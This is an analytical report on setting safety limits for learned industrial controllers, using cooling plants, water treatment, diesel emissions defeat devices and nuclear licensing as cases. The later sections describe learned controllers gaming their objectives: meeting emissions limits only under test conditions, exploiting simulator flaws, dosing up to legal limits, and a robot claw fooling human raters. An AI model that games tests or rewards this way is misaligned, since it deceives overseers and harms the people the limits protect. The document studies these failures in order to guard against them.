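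Luo and colleagues write that the controller achieved the savings while respecting the managers' constraints, but their detailed results show that it stayed within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller had. They had accepted from the start that some small violations were permissible. If the controller passed a limit by more than a tolerable amount, the plant automatically returned to the old rules, and Trane had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume.

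### How the developer sets part of the limit

The allowance for uncertainty in step 4 follows a short rule. The controller keeps an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where u is the operator's limit, μ is the mean of the ten networks' predictions for the sensor, and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread. The developer chooses α, which determines how much margin to leave for a given spread.

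Suppose the operator sets u at 45°F, the standard deviation is 0.5°F and the developer sets α at 2. The predicted mean must then be at most 45 − 2 × 0.5 = 44°F. The table shows the highest permitted mean for other invented values, with u fixed at 45°F.

| α | σ = 0.2°F | σ = 0.5°F | σ = 1°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 1 | 44.8 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| 2 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 43.0 |

The operator's limit stays the same, but the temperature the controller aims for varies by up to two degrees. That temperature can shift even if no one adjusts u or α, because daily retraining changes the spread of the predictions.

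Luo and colleagues set α to 1. If prediction errors were normally distributed and σ measured them correctly, an action at the edge of what the rule permits would have a 16% chance of breaking the limit. With α at 2, the chance would be 2.3%. A manager who set a limit of 45°F might be surprised by either figure. Warmer water generally takes less energy to produce, which favors actions near the edge.

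The real chance could be higher, because σ measures only how much the networks disagree. Ten networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. Searching many thousands of actions makes this worse, since an action whose temperature the networks underestimate is more likely to pass the filter and appear to use little energy.

It would make more sense for the operator to state, along with u, how often an exceedance is acceptable, and for the developer to adjust α until the plant's records match that frequency. The same α also set the penalty for uncertain energy predictions in step 5, so changing it for safety would also affect how the controller pursued savings. Using one value for the safety constraints and another for the energy predictions would avoid this.

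The developers made other choices that affected safety. Their networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which is too short for deciding whether to switch off a chiller that must then stay off for two hours. The developers therefore wrote separate rules for the number of chillers, based on engineering knowledge and past data about how many would be safe.

The choice of sensor also mattered. At times the 45°F limit applied to a sensor in the main supply pipe, while a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the pipe sensor would read 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, and it did comply with the limit as written. But if the pipe sensor was the one reading low, the water was really at 47°F, so the limit protects the building only if someone is responsible for checking the sensor.

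*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent controller for hotel cooling, with a fixed safety layer that no learned component can weaken. The layer limits valve movement to 10 percentage points in five minutes. It also allows the controller to take charge once its predicted rate of violations is below 40%, and removes it if the measured rate reaches 60%. So far the controller has only logged its recommendations, without acting on them. If it goes live with these settings, they will determine how long guests may have to put up with a bad controller, so the hotel's manager should have a say in them.

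### Limits inside the reward

The developer has more influence when the limits are part of the reward. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller this way for two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. It adjusted the fans and water valves of the units that blow cold air into the rooms. They report energy savings of 14% to 21% and no violations of safety or operating limits over more than 2,000 hours of operation in 2024.

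The savings cover only the room units, not the chillers that supply them, though checks found no noticeable extra load on the water system. The 20% and 21% savings come from autumn runs of one to just over two days, compared with the old controller's performance in early May. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), such savings figures are not always comparable and may be of little use for estimating what operators could save at their own sites.

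Zhan and colleagues took their main limit, 25°C in the cold aisles where the servers draw in air, from standard industry practice. After consulting engineers on site, they also limited the temperature of the air leaving each unit. The reward subtracted a penalty for each sensor, proportional to ln(1 + e^(T − ρ)), where T is the temperature and ρ is the limit. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. Because the penalty rises smoothly, no temperature is forbidden, and a large enough saving elsewhere in the reward could in principle outweigh the penalty for exceeding a limit.

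The weights determine how large a saving that would take. Zhan and colleagues calculated them from historical data so that the parts of the reward would have similar scales. This is a sensible way to start training, but it means nobody decided how much electricity was worth using to avoid a degree of overheating.

They checked whether the weight on cold-aisle temperature mattered, using a test room with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. Multiplying the weight by 5 or 10 made little difference to energy use, and the temperature stayed below the limit in every run. Each run lasted only six hours, so the test provides little evidence about rare faults. In the same room, two other learning methods used less energy but broke the limit.

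Changing the limit would also be harder here than in Luo and colleagues' system. An operator who wanted 24°C instead of 25°C would have to ask the developer to recalculate the rewards and retrain the policy.

The data centre's operator had a simpler form of control. The operator let the learned controller run four units in each room at first, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. Early on, the old controllers still ran most of the units and could have made up for some mistakes. An operator can easily judge how much equipment to hand over, even if they don't know what the weights in a reward should be.

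### When the operator's limits are enough

Operators can reasonably set their own limits when they would bear most of the loss from a bad limit and would notice a problem in time to correct it. A company that cools its own servers meets both conditions. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that the company keeps its data halls between 65 and 85°F and between 13% and 80% humidity. A regulator would have little reason to choose different limits. Within Meta's limits, a learned controller cut the energy used by supply fans at a pilot site by 20%.

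Data-centre operators are more likely to be too cautious than too lax. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) says that the risk of outages often leads to conservative management, and cites a finding that nearly 20% of high-impact data-centre incidents cost more than $1 million. In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) used a computer model of the cooling system at Frontier, a US supercomputer, to calculate that its pumps were moving 2.9 times as much water as thermal safety required. Some of that margin may be worth keeping, but a government that wanted to intervene would have a better case for saving electricity than for demanding more cooling.

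The case for leaving limits to the operator is weaker when the equipment belongs to someone else. The servers in Zhan and colleagues' experiment ran a large video-sharing website, whose owner would suffer if they failed. A contract can protect such an owner by setting a maximum temperature and making the operator pay for breaches. In a separate data centre trial, Zhang and colleagues used the terms of a service agreement as limits and saved up to 4.09% of energy without breaking them. A big customer can negotiate such terms and read its own servers' temperature sensors to check that the operator keeps to them.

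Other people have less bargaining power. In the mixed-use complex that Luo and colleagues studied, shoppers who felt too warm could leave and residents could complain to the management, but a patient in the clinic might be unable to do either. The building's manager can still choose the water temperature there, as long as the clinic's lease or health rules limit its room temperature. Badly maintained cooling towers can also harm passers-by by spreading the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia. A public authority should set the limits that protect passers-by, as with a refinery's neighbours.

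## Water treatment, where a stricter operating limit sits inside the legal one

People who drink tap water can't see whether it contains parasites and can rarely switch suppliers, so governments set legal limits that waterworks must meet when they clean it. Many plants work to a stricter limit of their own. A learned controller at such a plant could be given either limit, and the choice would noticeably change the water it produces.

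### RL Core's controllers

Martha White and Adam White, who study reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, co-founded RL Core to sell learned controllers to waterworks and other plants. The software changes setpoints, the target values for a plant's existing control system. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, it adjusts chemical doses, pumping and the speed of aeration blowers. It starts with a year or two of the plant's records and keeps learning in use. The software takes over work such as changing a dose every five minutes, which Martha White says operators have no time to do.

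In Drayton Valley, Alberta, the controller sets the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes small particles clump so a filter can catch them. Staff traditionally choose the dose by adding different amounts to samples of raw water and seeing which sample ends up clearest. Operators then add extra in case the water gets worse, according to Liu (2022), *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis from the Whites' research group. The extra coagulant costs money and can clog the filter membranes.

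RL Core agrees hard limits with the operators before a controller goes live. In *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025), Revan MacQueen, an engineer at the firm, says these limits cover chemical concentrations, pump speeds and stress on equipment. Amii, the Alberta institute where both Whites are fellows, published the piece. RL Core's *Safety Guardrails* also lists alarms, a button that switches the controller off, and limits on how far a setpoint can move in one step.

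As in the cooling plants, the software can always keep a command, such as pump speed, within a limit, but it has to predict whether a measured quantity, such as a concentration, will stay within one. A maximum dose also doesn't prevent the more dangerous mistake with coagulant, adding too little.

### Evidence for the savings

RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports that chemical costs fell by 13% and the plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to one. RL Core also reports 14.6% less backwashing (cleaning filters by pushing water through them in reverse) and 47% less scrubber chemical at the utility EPCOR. MacQueen puts the efficiency gains at 10–20% in some projects. RL Core's chief executive quoted WaterWorld a 15–20% power saving for a new customer, but that figure came from a simulation.

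These figures are much weaker evidence than the cooling trials, in which Luo and colleagues alternated the old and new controllers day by day. RL Core compares its controller with operators' dosing in 2025 but does not explain how it allowed for changes in the raw water. Cleaner raw water needs less coagulant whoever sets the dose. The case page also gives no figures for the cloudiness of the treated water, so the 13% could come from more accurate dosing or from letting the water get slightly cloudier.

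The university group's published work does not settle the question. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) is about predicting sensor readings at a water treatment plant. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, used logged data from Drayton Valley to choose settings for a learning algorithm, such as how fast it learns, but their software also only made predictions. According to Amii's *ISL Adapt*, Liu let a controller set the coagulant dose, but on a small pilot plant whose treated water went into the sewer.

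### The US limits on turbidity

Turbidity is the cloudiness of water, measured in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). Regulators limit it largely because a filter that lets particles through may also let through *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea. In the Federal Register (1998), where US agencies publish and explain new rules, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited eight studies of filters that kept turbidity below 0.3 NTU. The studies indicated that such filters should remove at least 99% of the parasite if the plant also coagulates the water properly.

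*Enhanced Filtration and Disinfection* (1998), the current rule for larger water systems in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits turbidity in the combined filter effluent, the mixed water from all of a plant's filters. In plants with conventional or direct filtration, turbidity must be at most 0.3 NTU in at least 95% of each month's readings and must never exceed 1 NTU. A companion rule, *What strengthened combined filter effluent turbidity limits must my system meet?* (2002), sets the same limits for systems serving fewer than 10,000 people. For other technologies, such as membranes, the state sets the limits after the plant has shown what its filters can do.

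The Drayton Valley plant uses membranes and is in Canada, so these US limits do not apply to it. But its operators and engineers told Liu that the maximum allowed was also 0.3 NTU.

Compliance depends on readings taken every four hours, which makes 180 in a 30-day month. A plant may record nine readings (5%) above 0.3 NTU as long as none is above 1 NTU. A tenth reading above 0.3 would break the rule, because 170 out of 180 is 94.4%, below the required 95%. The nine readings can be consecutive, which would mean about a day and a half of cloudy water.

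Both limits are needed because the 95% limit alone would allow nine readings of any height each month, and the 1 NTU limit alone would allow 0.9 NTU all month. In constrained training, each reading above 0.3 NTU adds 1 to a monthly total that must not exceed 9, and a separate limit of 1 NTU applies at every step.

A developer who used the more common limit on expected cost, with d = 9, would get a controller that often violated the legal limit. If every reading had an independent 5% chance of exceeding 0.3 NTU, there would be nine exceedances a month on average, but ten or more in about 41% of months. The developer would have to lower d to about 4 to bring that share below 1%. Exceedances probably cluster during storms, in which case even 4 would be too high.

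### Who samples and what follows an exceedance

The plant measures its own water, but the Code's *Analytical and monitoring requirements* say that the person who takes the readings must have the state's approval and use an approved method. The plant also monitors each filter continuously and records the result every 15 minutes. Within ten days of the end of each month, it reports to the state how many readings it took, what share met the 0.3 NTU limit, and the date and value of any reading above 1 NTU.

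One reading of 0.4 NTU only uses up one of the nine. After a reading above 1 NTU, the plant must inform the state by the end of the next business day and consult the state within 24 hours about whether to issue an urgent public notice. If they do not consult in time, the plant must issue the notice within the following 24 hours, according to J. J. Keller's *Form, manner, and frequency of notice*.

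The plant must report any individual filter that reads above 1 NTU twice in a row, and must assess the filter within 14 days if this happens in three consecutive months. If a filter reads above 2 NTU twice in a row in two consecutive months, the plant must arrange an evaluation by the state or an approved third party.

These duties apply whether a person or a learned controller chose the dose, so a state can enforce them without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. Enforcement does depend on accurate meters. If the controller and the official record share a meter that drifts low, the controller will underdose and the record will show nothing wrong. Readings from individual filters offer a partial check.

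### Stricter goals

EPA's *Goals and Operational Guidelines for those Pursuing Optimization* (2024) recommends that combined filter effluent stay at or below 0.10 NTU 95% of the time, a third of the legal limit. For membranes, the goal is 0.05 NTU in the water from each filter. Iowa has adopted a similar goal in its *Turbidity optimization goals* (2025), and Health Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* mentions a target of 0.1 NTU.

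| Limit on combined filter effluent | Status | Readings that count |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 1 NTU | US law | One every four hours |
| At most 0.3 NTU in 95% of readings each month | US law | One every four hours |
| Never above 0.30 NTU | Iowa, voluntary | At least one a minute |
| At most 0.10 NTU on 95% of days each year | Iowa, voluntary | The day's highest, from readings at least once a minute |

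The voluntary goals also measure cloudiness more strictly. A two-hour burst of cloudy water can fall between the four-hourly readings used for legal compliance, but it would set the day's maximum under Iowa's goal. These bursts are most likely just after a plant has cleaned a filter. Iowa does not use the extra data to judge legal compliance unless they are identical to the compliance data, so plants have less reason to avoid collecting them.

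Plants have good reasons to leave a margin. When EPA sent laboratories identical samples of between 0.35 and 0.72 NTU, the standard deviation of their results was slightly under 20%. A meter that reads 20% low shows 0.30 NTU when the water is at 0.375. The plant also responds slowly. Liu found that a change in the coagulant dose took at least 30 minutes to affect the filtered water, so an operator who waited until turbidity reached 0.3 NTU would act too late.

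EPA assumed that plants would aim for 0.2 NTU to be sure of meeting its 0.3 NTU turbidity limit. It therefore estimated that roughly half of systems would change their treatment, even though about 78% already met the limit before it took effect.

### How an optimiser uses up the allowance

A controller given the legal limit gains nothing by keeping that margin. Suppose it earns more reward for using less coagulant and loses none for cloudiness within the limit. Whenever the water is clearer than the limit requires, the controller can earn more reward by dosing a little less. Its best policy is to run at the limit, or to stop dosing altogether if the water stays clear enough without coagulant.

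In a hypothetical plant with steady raw water, a dose of 6 mL a minute gives a turbidity of 0.1 NTU, 4 mL gives 0.3 NTU and 1 mL gives 1 NTU. The table shows what a perfect optimiser would do over a month's 180 readings.

| Limit given to the controller | Average dose (mL/min) | Readings above 0.3 NTU | Average turbidity (NTU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 NTU at every reading | 6.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 NTU at every reading | 4.00 | 0 | 0.30 |
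| Both legal limits, exactly as written | 3.85 | 9 | 0.335 |

All three policies are legal. Raising the operating limit from 0.1 to 0.3 NTU saves a third of the coagulant, and a firm could truthfully advertise that saving even though the controller doses no better than before. Using the nine exceptions as well saves less than 4% more and leaves none for a broken pump later in the month.

With real raw water, the exceptions would probably come at worse times than this. The controller would save the most by using them when the water needed the most coagulant, such as after heavy rain, when more parasites may be washing into the river.

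A limit of 0.3 NTU may be safe enough for the law but not for a controller, because EPA chose that number expecting many plants to stay well below it. If learned controllers moved those plants up to the limit, people would drink cloudier water than the agency had expected, without any plant breaking the rule.

### Two thresholds on the pilot plant

Liu tried both limits at Drayton Valley. The first reward penalised every unit of coagulant but penalised turbidity only above 0.3 NTU. In all five runs, the controller learned to cut the dose to zero. The runs took place in the winter of 2021, when ice and snow kept dirt out of the source water and turbidity stayed below 0.3 NTU anyway. They therefore show that the controller removed the operators' buffer completely, but not what it would have done with dirty water.

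Zero was the best dose for that reward, but the reward did not include free chlorine. Liu learned from engineers and operators that the plant also had to keep enough of it in the water for disinfection. Coagulation removes organic matter that would otherwise use up chlorine, so a controller that stops dosing could weaken disinfection while the water stays clear. In a plant with sand filters, it could also make the turbidity limit a weaker safeguard against *Cryptosporidium*, because EPA's evidence on the parasite assumed proper coagulation.

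The second reward included a measure of organic matter and penalised turbidity of 0.1 NTU or more, which Liu says "resembles the practice of the operators". The controller lost at least 5 points for each step at or above 0.1 NTU, and could gain at most 1 by cutting the dose from its maximum to zero. Briefly crossing the limit could therefore raise the total reward only if it allowed at least five steps at a lower dose. The results were weak. One run of about ten hours showed no improvement. Another, with more time between decisions, did better, but Liu warns that this may have been due to luck or cleaner incoming water.

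Liu also smoothed the turbidity readings, discarding any that were more than about 0.05 NTU from their running average. This removes noise, but it would also hide a real failure. If a torn membrane suddenly raised turbidity from 0.05 to 0.5 NTU, the software would discard every new reading as an error and the reward would not change.

### Which number to give the controller

The operator should give the controller the stricter goal, 0.1 NTU for most filters or 0.05 for membranes, and expect the water to stay close to that number most of the time. Operators who have been running at 0.04 NTU may want to set a lower goal. The controller also needs limits on whatever else the coagulant protects, such as chlorine, and perhaps a minimum dose.

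A separate run-time monitor that checks the unsmoothed signal every minute can be used to enforce the legal limit. It has to intervene early. If turbidity is rising by 0.1 NTU every half hour and a new dose takes half an hour to work, intervening at 0.2 NTU is only just soon enough. A plant that can send filtered water to waste has more time, because it can keep the cloudy water from customers while the new dose takes effect.

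## Diesel engines, where a legal limit was met only on the test

A waterworks measures its water every four hours all year, so cloudy water usually shows up in its records. In the 1990s, EPA certified truck engines with a 20-minute laboratory test. Engine makers programmed the engines' computers to meet the legal limit on the test and to save fuel on the highway, where EPA said the engines emitted two to three times the limit. Volkswagen later did much the same with cars. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash describe the truck case in *The Law of the Test* (2017) and summarise it in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

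Engineers wrote the rules that these engines' computers followed, but a learned controller could develop similar behaviour without anyone writing a rule for it.

### How the engines passed

Nitrogen oxides are gases in diesel exhaust that contribute to smog and to harmful particles in the air. The limit in this case was 4.0 grams per horsepower-hour, a unit of engine work. To sell an engine, its maker needed an EPA certificate and had to show that a representative engine met the limit on the Federal Test Procedure, which simulated only city driving.

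A diesel engine's computer decides when to inject fuel into each cylinder. Injecting it earlier saves fuel but produces more nitrogen oxides. EPA alleged that from 1987 to 1998 engine makers' software changed the timing on the highway but not during the test (*United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc.*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2002). *Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004) reports that EPA estimated the fuel saving at 4–8%.

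The law already banned "defeat devices", which the regulations defined as devices that make emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect. The engine makers replied that the 4.0-gram limit applied only under test conditions, and that the rules did not clearly prohibit their injection timing.

Morriss and colleagues, whose research Caterpillar partly funded, argue that EPA staff had known about the practice for years. In 1991, Mercedes-Benz showed EPA staff data on a competitor's engine that changed its timing after running longer than the test. EPA said it discovered the problem only in 1997, when it retested an engine. If Morriss and colleagues are right, EPA went on certifying engines with a test that some of its staff knew to be inadequate.

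### The 1998 settlements

Seven diesel engine makers, with 95% of the US market, denied that their software was illegal but settled in October 1998. They agreed to spend more than $1 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998). This included an $83.4 million civil penalty and $109.5 million for projects to reduce pollution. EPA expected the makers to spend most of the rest on making cleaner new engines, rebuilding old ones and doing further testing.

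The government said the makers had sold 1.3 million of these engines, which had emitted 1.3 million tons of excess nitrogen oxides in 1998 alone. That was 6% of all nitrogen oxide emissions from vehicles and industry. Coglianese and Nash write that the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.

The settlements kept the old test and added new ones.

| Test | Conditions | Limit |
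|---|---|---|
| Federal Test Procedure | City driving | 4.0 grams, then 2.5 from October 2002 |
| Euro III | 13 steady combinations of speed and load, closer to highway driving | 6.0 grams at first, then 2.5 from October 2002 for highway engines |
| Not-to-exceed | A specified range of operation | About 1.25 times the Federal Test Procedure limit |
| Transient not-to-exceed | Short bursts, such as accelerating after a stop | A separate limit after October 2002 |

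Makers also had to test engines in use, to check that they stayed within the limits as they aged.

The old limit was similar to a ceiling on expected cost, because low emissions at one moment could offset high emissions at another. The not-to-exceed limit is closer to a limit on every step. It would be 5 grams (1.25 times 4.0), so an engine that emitted 8 grams on the highway would fail no matter how little it emitted in town. General Motors' chief engineer complained that the same limit now applied to a fully loaded engine climbing a hill on a hot day and to an unloaded one going downhill.

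The cost estimates show how much the old test had missed. In 1997, EPA estimated that cutting the limit from 4.0 to 2.5 grams would cost $300 to $800 per engine, assuming that engines actually met the 4.0-gram limit. In 2002, it started from engines that emitted 6.0 grams and estimated the cost of reaching 2.5 grams at $8,943, including $3,620 for extra fuel over the engine's life. Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel put the cost at $14,189 and asked for more time, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused.

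Morriss and colleagues object that EPA used a lawsuit to impose what were really new regulations, avoiding the public debate that rulemaking requires. *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms* replies that the case was a genuine action to enforce existing law. The objection has some force where the settlements created new limits. Government lawyers and seven firms negotiated the factor of 1.25, and the public could comment only on the finished agreement.

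### Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes California routes with varied driving conditions, and one car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

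Government tests then found software that tracked the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* reports that the software reduced emissions when these readings matched those of a typical test. The steering wheel helped identify a test because a car tested on rollers does not have to turn corners. Volkswagen concealed the practice for nearly seven years and received a $14.7 billion judgment against it.

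### Evasion and unintended fitting

In both cases, a public authority had set the limit to protect the people who breathe the exhaust, which is a regulator's job. But in practice the limit applied only under the conditions the authority measured.

A firm can deliberately meet a limit only on the test, as Volkswagen did, or falsify the results. In a consent decree that EPA (2026) published, the US government alleges that the truck maker Hino regularly altered its emission test data for over a decade, affecting about 105,000 highway engines.

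Engineers can also fit an engine to a test without meaning to deceive anyone. They have to tune it for some set of conditions, and the official test is the obvious choice. Morriss and colleagues note that engines tuned for the US test did badly on European tests, and vice versa. Daniel Carder, who led the West Virginia laboratory, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a car emitting three to four times its laboratory level on the road would not be surprising, but that a factor of 20 would indicate a different control strategy.

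However, the size of the gap does not prove intent. The truck engines exceeded their limit by less than the gap Carder considered unsurprising in cars, yet even Morriss and colleagues accept that the manufacturers had programmed the engines to minimise emissions during the test.

A learned controller could also end up meeting the limit only on the test, as an invented example shows. Suppose an engine does 30% of its work in town and 70% on the highway, and the test covers only town driving. Injecting fuel late produces 4 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour. Injecting it early produces 10 grams but uses 6% less fuel.

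| Injection timing | Grams on the test | Average grams on the road | Fuel used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late everywhere | 4.0 | 4.0 | 100% |
| Late in town, early on the highway | 4.0 | 8.2 | 95.8% |
| Early everywhere | 10.0 | 10.0 | 94% |

The developer rewards fuel savings in all driving but counts nitrogen oxides only on the test, with a limit of 4 grams. The best policy is then to inject late in town and early on the highway. The controller can follow this policy without any information about the test, as long as it has a sensor reading, such as speed, that differs between town and highway.

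Learned controllers are therefore more likely than hand-written ones to fit the test without anyone intending it. They could also make deliberate evasion harder to prove. A firm could choose training conditions knowing that the controller would meet the limit only on the test, and investigators would find no line of code that recognises the test.

### Learned controllers that exploited a flaw

The developer in this example could fix the problem by counting emissions everywhere. But training usually takes place in a simulator, which has its own errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) warns that a reinforcement learning algorithm will inevitably find and exploit tiny inaccuracies in a learned simulator. "Inevitably" may be too strong, but there are good examples of this.

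In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues trained a controller for a soft robotic fish. Their simulator calculated thrust from the tail's speed at each instant and ignored the swirling wake that a real fish uses. Tail speed depends on stroke size times frequency, so a stroke a quarter as large and four times as frequent gives the same simulated thrust. When the controller could command the motor directly, it settled on a tiny, rapid flutter, which the researchers had never checked against real water.

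Capping the motor's speed did not help, because the controller made the strokes smaller and faster to reach the same speed. Smoothing the commands pushed the frequency higher still. A hard ceiling on frequency, set to the range in which the real fish had been measured, did work. With that ceiling, the fish came within 5 cm of a stationary target in 11 of 22 attempts in an outdoor pool. Maloney and colleagues expected the flutter to fail in real water, but the evidence that the controller exploited the model comes from the simulator.

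*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes an error that concealed a safety failure. The researchers rebuilt a simulator for a walking robot by training neural networks on recordings of the robot that contained no falls. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes when tested under realistic physics. A developer who set a limit of one fall in 100 episodes would have seen the policies pass easily in the learned simulators.

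A controller can also exploit the way people measure success. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched video of a robot claw and judged which attempts to grasp an object looked best. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth.

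### Remedies and their record

A ban on defeat devices gives a regulator grounds to punish evasion, but it has been a weak deterrent. In 1995, General Motors settled a case over defeat devices in 500,000 Cadillacs, and Volkswagen used such a device years after the truck settlements.

A ban that depends on the maker's intent might not cover a learned controller. In a 1972 memo, the EPA considered devices illegal when their makers intended them to "beat the test", and the developer in the invented example had no such intention. The later regulation is based mainly on a device's effect in normal use, so it would cover the learned policy much better.

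Limits across the whole operating range led manufacturers to redesign their engines. In 2002, Cummins and Mack won certificates for engines that recirculated some of their exhaust to reduce nitrogen oxides. The Department of Justice had predicted that the settlements would cut total nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel engines by a third by 2003.

Even a test that covers a wide range of operating conditions can leave some out. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101*, emissions can rise drastically when a truck idles or carries a light load, because the exhaust controls fall below the roughly 200°C they need to work. The federal test also left out these conditions, and the group expected EPA to add a low-load test. In July 2026, EPA proposed amendments to the rules for engines from model year 2027 onwards. Environmental groups oppose the amendments in NRDC's *Comments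 on Proposed Rule* (2026).

On-road measurement has the best record of finding problems. Coglianese writes in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review) that regulators caught Volkswagen only because a small non-profit had paid for road tests. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder later measured highway emissions from Ram 1500 pickups at up to about 25 times the US standard (*On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*).

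European regulators were already drafting a road test when ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. Biofuels Digest's *NOxgate expands* reports that 93% of the cars exceeded the European nitrogen oxide limit and that average emissions were seven times that level. These results made a strong case for a road test, but they cannot show how well it has worked since.

The European Union made road tests part of the approval of new car models in 2017. It also set a conformity factor, the multiple of the laboratory limit that a car may emit on the road. The factor for nitrogen oxides was 2.1 at first, so a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could legally emit 168 on the road. The EU later reduced the factor to 1.43, which allowed about 114 milligrams. Some allowance is reasonable because portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, but the body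 that sets the factor in effect sets the limit for the road.

Unannounced testing prevents a firm from preparing a special engine or adjusting an engine the night before. But Volkswagen's software recognised the test from the car's own sensors, so an inspector who arrived without warning and ran the standard cycle would still have seen low emissions. Inspectors also have to vary the speed, load and duration in ways the firm cannot predict.

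Developers could also restrict a learned controller to what they have tested, as the fish's designers did with the frequency ceiling in Maloney and colleagues' work. Diesel regulators instead widened the test to cover more of what engines did. In the invented example, a developer could forbid any injection timing not used on the test, which would rule out early injection on the highway. This would probably waste some fuel, and the regulator would still need road measurements because a timing that is clean in town might be dirty under a heavy load.

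The Volkswagen case is not a good reason for regulators to prescribe equipment instead of setting limits, because a rule requiring particular emission controls would not have stopped the company. Its cars had equipment that could meet the limit in the laboratory, and software reduced the equipment's effect on the road. An inspector checking for the equipment would therefore have found it in place. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese accepts that gaming and fraud can arise under any type of rule, although he thinks performance standards may make some of these problems more likely.

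## Nuclear reactors, where the regulator approves the method and the operator calculates the limit

The operator of a US nuclear reactor works under limits that apply for as long as the plant runs, whereas truck engine makers had to pass a laboratory test before they could sell an engine. The reactor operator proposes the limits, called technical specifications, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes them binding by including them in the plant's licence.

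Some of a reactor's operating limits change whenever the operator loads new fuel. Since 1988, the NRC has let operators calculate many of these limits themselves, using methods it has approved. The same approach might suit a learned controller, whose behaviour changes whenever its developer retrains it.

### Technical specifications

The federal rule on technical specifications, 10 CFR 50.36, dates from 1968. It requires an applicant for a licence to propose the specifications and summarise the reasons for them (eCFR, *Technical specifications*). The specifications come from the plant's safety analysis, in which engineers calculate what would happen in a range of faults and accidents. In an example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch leads to the same limit in the licence. The NRC can also add specifications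 that the operator did not propose.

Three types of specification set limits on the plant.

| Type | What it covers | What the operator must do after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | A quantity, such as pressure, that must stay within bounds to protect a barrier against the release of radioactivity | Shut down, notify the NRC, find the cause and wait for permission to restart |
| Limiting safety system setting | The value at which an automatic protective device acts | Take appropriate action if the device does not work as required, which may mean shutting down |
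| Limiting condition for operation | The minimum equipment or performance that safe operation requires | Shut down or follow the remedial steps in the specifications |

Limiting conditions also cover the starting conditions used in the accident calculations. If engineers assumed that the coolant would be below a certain temperature when an accident began, the operator has to keep it below that temperature, or the calculation no longer applies. Surveillance requirements, another type of specification, are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the plant is keeping to its limits.

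Unlike a waterworks, which is allowed nine cloudy readings a month, a reactor that exceeds a safety limit even once must shut down until the NRC lets it restart. It earns nothing while shut down, so the operator has a strong financial reason to keep a margin.

### How a trip setting gets its margin

A trip is an automatic shutdown. The rule requires the trip to act early enough to correct a fault before the reactor passes a safety limit. Engineers therefore work backwards from the safety limit to an instrument setting.

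The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the safety analysis shows that the fuel stays within its safety limit in every fault studied if the shutdown begins by the time the reactor's true power reaches 118% of its licensed maximum. This value is the analytical limit, and the analysis already allows for the time the control rods take to drop into the core. The power instrument may read up to 5 percentage points low, so with the trip set at 118%, the true power could reach 123% before the shutdown began. The setting must therefore be at most 118 − 5 = 113%.

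The 5 points might combine a sensor error of up to 4 points with electronic drift of up to 3 points between calibrations. If the errors are independent, engineers commonly take the square root of the sum of their squares, √(4² + 3²) = 5. Adding the errors directly would give 7 points and a setting of 111%. An inspector who saw only the final setting could not tell which formula the operator had used, so the regulator has to approve the formula as well.

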